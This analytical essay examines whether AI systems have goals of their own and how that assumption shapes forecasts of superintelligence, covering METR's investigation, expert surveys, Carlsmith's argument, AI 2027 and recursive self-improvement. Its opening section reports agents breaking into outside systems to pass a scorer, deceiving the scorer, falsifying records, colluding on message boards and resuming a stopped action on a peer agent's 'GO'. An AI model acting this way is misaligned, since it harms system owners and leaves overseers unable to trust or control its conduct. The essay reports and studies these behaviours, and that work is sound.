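| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
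| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents often recognised that the attack lay outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed this as manipulative, although both were using systems that agents had broken into. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

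METR's account is limited as evidence about motive. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about and could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the research model, so they could not change its instructions and see what happened.

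### Whose goal the agents were pursuing

Bengio attributes such incidents to the way developers train models. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he repeated his warning that models pick up human goals from the text they imitate. He added that a model trained with reinforcement learning keeps acting after training as if rewards were still coming, and that agents whose goals overlap have a reason to cooperate. He says that words like "seek" are shorthand for a mechanism and that his argument does not require the systems to be conscious.

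Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, published her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). A reader commented that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description. On this simpler reading, the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating or influencing the scorer had become useful ways to do that. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that Samuel Hammond draws a similar distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

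The simpler reading explains most of the attack. Nearly all the agents in METR's sample were looking for information about the scorer, and they mostly tried to deceive the scorer rather than people. They were after a passing mark, much as a student might break into an office to find the marking scheme. That isn't quite the same as pursuing their assigned goal too far, because they had been told to use one particular flaw and warned that any other method would fail.

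Nobody assigned the aim of passing tests by any available route, and there are signs that it carries over from one task to another. OpenAI describes an agent with a different task, recreating a software package, that exploited its testing system to copy the original. If training has taught a model to pursue this aim whatever the task, then the model has a modest goal of its own, though it can act on that goal only once somebody sets it a task.

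The message boards also suggest that some of the behaviour comes from training. Agents had been using a board since May. OpenAI wiped it in early July while repairing its systems, and within days new agents that had not seen the old messages built another. The habit must therefore have come from the model's weights or from the situation, since agents with the same problem and tools might well find the same solution twice. OpenAI thinks it grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together.

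Devotion to a task is a weaker explanation for why the agents helped each other. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would be useful to the others. In many cases the sacrifice was small, since the agent believed it had already spoiled its chances by seeing the flag. But one agent with a large budget left gave up its run after others pressed it to. Bengio's account of cooperation doesn't fit this very well. An agent that cared only about its own reward would let others take the risks, and METR noticed no such free-riding. A habit of teamwork learned in training seems a better explanation.

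OpenAI says that agents also adopted goals from one another. One agent stopped because it thought that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on. An agent that adopts a goal this easily may drop it just as easily, but while the message board existed, agents that had only just started could pick up the goal there. This resembles an agent writing a goal into a file for its next run to find, except that hundreds of agents were reading the message board.

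After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises other systems during ExploitGym tasks. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses. If one stable aim had guided everything the model did, changing the software and instructions should not have had such a large effect, unless the model was hiding the aim.

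Cotra is more alarmed than the simpler reading would suggest. She had expected the agents to be stealing answers, but was surprised by how many were involved, how they cooperated and how they tried to falsify their own records. She concedes that they were not trying very hard to hide from people, but thinks they could easily have hidden if their aim had been to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer. Her warning about what such agents can do is fair, but the investigation did not test whether this model's goals would lead it to resist shutdown to protect its score.

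### Judgements about deployed models

Evidence from inside the companies is harder to obtain. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, none of the four companies had observed a model with long-term goals of gaining power, in training or in use. METR acknowledged that the companies' monitoring had gaps. The assessment also ended two months before OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages.

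## How assumptions about intelligence change forecasts of superintelligence

Tests of current models leave much unknown about future ones, so forecasters have to rely on assumptions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts about their assumptions. The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views of AI. Of all respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs.

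People who expected AI systems to be tools also tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. But someone could consistently hold the first belief and reject the other two.

Many of the experts knew little about the arguments. The paper's table shows that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among those more familiar with the idea, 29% expected AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Alternatively, people who already worry about AI may be the ones who read about it. Field had respondents read a short passage about AI, which hardly changed anyone's mind.

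The survey is a rough guide at best. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Only 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship that funded the survey. The safety researchers' average answers are all multiples of one seventh, so they seem to come from only seven people.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Changing an assumption in a forecast that uses explicit numbers shows how much that assumption matters. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in April 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true.

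| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
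| This permanently disempowers all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. If we think, as Karnofsky once hoped, that tools would do most of what people want, we might lower the probability of the second premise, the incentive to build agents, from 80% to 30%. The result then falls to about 2%.

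This estimate is out of date, since Carlsmith added a note in May 2022 raising his overall figure to more than 10%. The second premise is also harder to dispute now, because companies have been rapidly building agents since then. A sceptic today would do better to question the third premise, by arguing that an agent can work hard on assigned goals without acquiring others. Lowering that premise's probability from 40% to 10% reduces the original estimate to about 1.3%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes the role of goals explicit in its version of the argument, in which some systems "will seek power in order to achieve their goals".

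Carlsmith warned against relying too heavily on multiplying the premises' probabilities. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument with more premises tends to get a lower total. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, but ten give 35%. When people judge a later premise, they may also find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. And a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false, so he regarded the total as a lower bound.

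### AI 2027 and Plan A

Assumptions are harder to spot in a forecast that takes the form of a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how AI might become superintelligent. In its scenario, AI speeds up AI research so much that, during 2027, a company goes from fully automating its coding to having a superintelligence. In one ending, "race", AI with goals its makers did not intend takes over. In the other, "slowdown", people keep control. The forecasters said they aimed for predictive accuracy. They considered 2027 the most likely year, although their median forecasts were somewhat later.

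The assumption that AI will have its own goals affects how forecasts end much more than their dates, as the forecasters' reasons for changing those dates show. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, a figure later revised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because models were completing longer coding tasks than expected. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two indicators, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers.

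The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. None of the indicators behind these dates measures whether a system has goals.

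The same group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, presents a recommendation, which it calls Plan A, rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

Séb Krier objected that the plan assumes what he calls the "Sand God" view of advanced AI, in which AI has drives, is inherently misaligned, and will inevitably take over because of instrumental convergence. He said he was questioning whether advanced capability must come "packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own", not how capable AI might become. He prefers Drexler's way of thinking about AI.

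*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the scenario contains many AIs with many different goals and values. It adds that the group expects a smooth acceleration over months or years rather than a sudden leap. The first point answers the objection to "unitary" AI better than the objection to AI with "drives of its own", since each of the many AIs still has goals. The response links to an earlier document on why AIs would have goals, but calls it mostly obsolete.

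Whether there are "many" AIs depends on how we count them. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo described a future directed by "the values of one to 10 minds". A million copies of one model share the same weights, so by his count they could be a single mind. Krier could respond by citing the Hugging Face incident, in which agents running mostly on one model disagreed about whether to join the attack. If instructions and messages can make copies of the same model disagree, we cannot assume that the copies will act together.

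The two sides also disagree about the source of their disagreement. One Plan A author suspects that Krier does not really believe in superintelligence, partly because Krier doubts that economic growth will reach 50% in 2032. A reader replied that people often agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about how quickly that would change the world.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that change will be slow. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

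Their forecast depends on how long a new ability takes to have effects. Suppose a model learns to read X-rays as well as a radiologist. Somebody still has to turn it into a product, regulators have to approve it, and hospitals have to reorganise their work around it. Better models do not remove these steps, so AI could improve very quickly while the economy changes slowly.

Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast of slow change assumes that AI mostly acts through companies and people who follow the rules. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. The same would be true of an AI that broke rules to pursue an aim of its own, so the forecast depends more than it appears to on whether AI systems will have such aims.

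Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified and narrowed their position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained that the core of their view is an account of cause and effect, not a list of predicted impacts. They thought it strange that interest in their essay grew when GPT-5 disappointed people, since one product is little evidence about the long-run course of AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He takes this possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. He argues that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

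| | How AI improves | Goals of its own | Effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Very fast, as AI speeds up AI research | Likely by default | Enormous within a few years |
| Krier | Could become superintelligent, but without a sudden leap | Not a necessary part of the package | Slower, because law and organisations take time |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Possibly fast | Wrong way to think about AI | Transformative, but gradual |

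Views from different rows can be combined. Someone who accepts the first row's view of speed and the third row's view of goals would expect extremely capable tools very soon.

### The intelligence explosion

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts that in 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Thorstad lists Bostrom, Russell and David Chalmers among those who later defended the idea.

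Good's definition does not need a single scale of intelligence, since a machine that beats everyone at everything ranks first however we weight different abilities. His next step, to an intelligence explosion, is weaker because each machine might improve on the last by too little to sustain one. Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to build AI that doubles the speed of its research.

- If the next doubling takes the same amount of research, it will need only 6 months, the one after that 3 months, and so on. An endless series of doublings would fit into 24 months.
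- If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, every one of them will need 12 months. Progress will be exponential but steady.
- If each takes three times as much, the doublings will need 12 months, then 18, then 27. Progress will slow down, although every machine is better than the one before.

Only the first case is an explosion, and Good's argument does not show that we are in it.

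Chollet attacked the argument in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. According to the summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he denied that general intelligence exists and saw the brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He thought that our environment limits what we achieve more than our brains do, and that most human intelligence is stored in our civilisation, so a much cleverer brain would not get far by itself. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expected progress to continue at a linear pace, as he thought it had in science.

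The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, argued in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that fast progress does not always need Good's loop, since programs had recently become much better at Go very quickly without redesigning themselves. Chollet had also complained that believers treat intelligence as a kind of superpower, and MIRI replied that this is how human intelligence would look to a chimpanzee.

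Even if Chollet is right that general intelligence does not exist, AI could still speed up the research that improves it. A machine would need to be good at AI research to do this, but not at comforting a child or repairing a roof. Drexler's collection of AI services could do it too, since one of the services is developing new ones. Chollet's stronger objection is that the environment limits what intelligence can achieve, which resembles Kevin Kelly's criticism of "thinkism". Even a very intelligent machine would need chips and would have to wait for the results of its experiments.

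For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

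Other companies have reported progress in the same direction. Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu partly credited recursive self-improvement for his company's recent gains. OpenAI rated one of its models "High" for self-improvement for the first time, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026).

These findings count against Chollet's prediction of a linear pace, at least for AI itself. The need for chips and experiments has not so far stopped AI from speeding up AI research. The findings also weaken Newport's complaint in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that recursive self-improvement is a trope futurists have repeated since Good. Newport wrote in September, before METR published its assessment. He could still be right that superintelligence requires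 many key innovations nobody has made yet.

The intelligence explosion Good described would require more than METR found. At Anthropic, people and AI systems improve the next model together, which is still some way from a machine designing its own successor. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Here it seems to be a company, with its staff, its chips and several generations of models. Claude wrote 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software by May, but writing code is only part of research, so the limit Gwern described applies here too. If AI did 40% of the work instantly, research would go about 1.7 times as fast, and no faster until AI took over more of the work.

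Lifland and colleagues infer a speed-up of that size from METR's figures. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, one so large by November had less than a 4% chance. A single measurement cannot show which of the three cases above we are in, so the trend matters. When they use only the November figure, the model's median date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The date moves later when they add an estimate of 1.2 times for May, because the speed-up then appears to have grown more slowly than it usually does in the model.

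Their date does not depend on an intelligence explosion, however. One of their simpler methods extends the recent pace in a straight line and still gives July or September 2027. AI could therefore overtake human researchers soon even if progress is linear from now on, as Chollet expected.

METR's estimate of the acceleration depends partly on the assumption of a single scale, because METR relied partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number, as Ho and colleagues did. The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear answers. If models have improved fastest at such tasks, the index will overstate their progress at managing a team or judging which research question is worth asking. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted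 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Forecasts that do not depend on AI's own goals

In Field's survey, people who expected AIs to be tools were less worried about catastrophe. It makes sense for that expectation to lower forecasts of Carlsmith's kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power for themselves, but it is a poor reason to lower other forecasts.

Someone who agrees with Soares that difficult work requires wanting something, and who doubts that AI will want anything, should expect AI to get stuck on difficult work. But if Christiano is right that a stated question can supply the goal, an AI without goals of its own is no less capable. Lacking them might even remove an obstacle, because an AI that cared about its own aims could hesitate to build a successor with different ones.

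Christiano rejects Soares's argument but is still very worried. According to Way Into AI, he now thinks the chance of an AI takeover within a year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". These views are consistent because he always accepted that training might give systems dangerous aims.

Misuse doesn't require an AI to have goals of its own, because a person supplies the goal. A model that helps someone design a pathogen is more dangerous the better it follows instructions. Several critics of the single-agent picture accept that misuse is dangerous. Krier favours ordinary trial and error for most AI policy but makes an exception for a few risks, such as biosecurity. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept this danger but would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict AI. They argue that AI is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium that is hard to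 get. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, they say, and rivals can match the best systems within months.

Concentrated power is also a risk whether or not AI has goals of its own. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, people keep control of the AI, and a small committee ends up directing the most powerful systems in the world. The AI Futures Project worries about companies gaining this kind of power, and Krier worries more about governments. Obedient systems could make the problem worse. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI with no goal except the one it receives would do their jobs without refusing.
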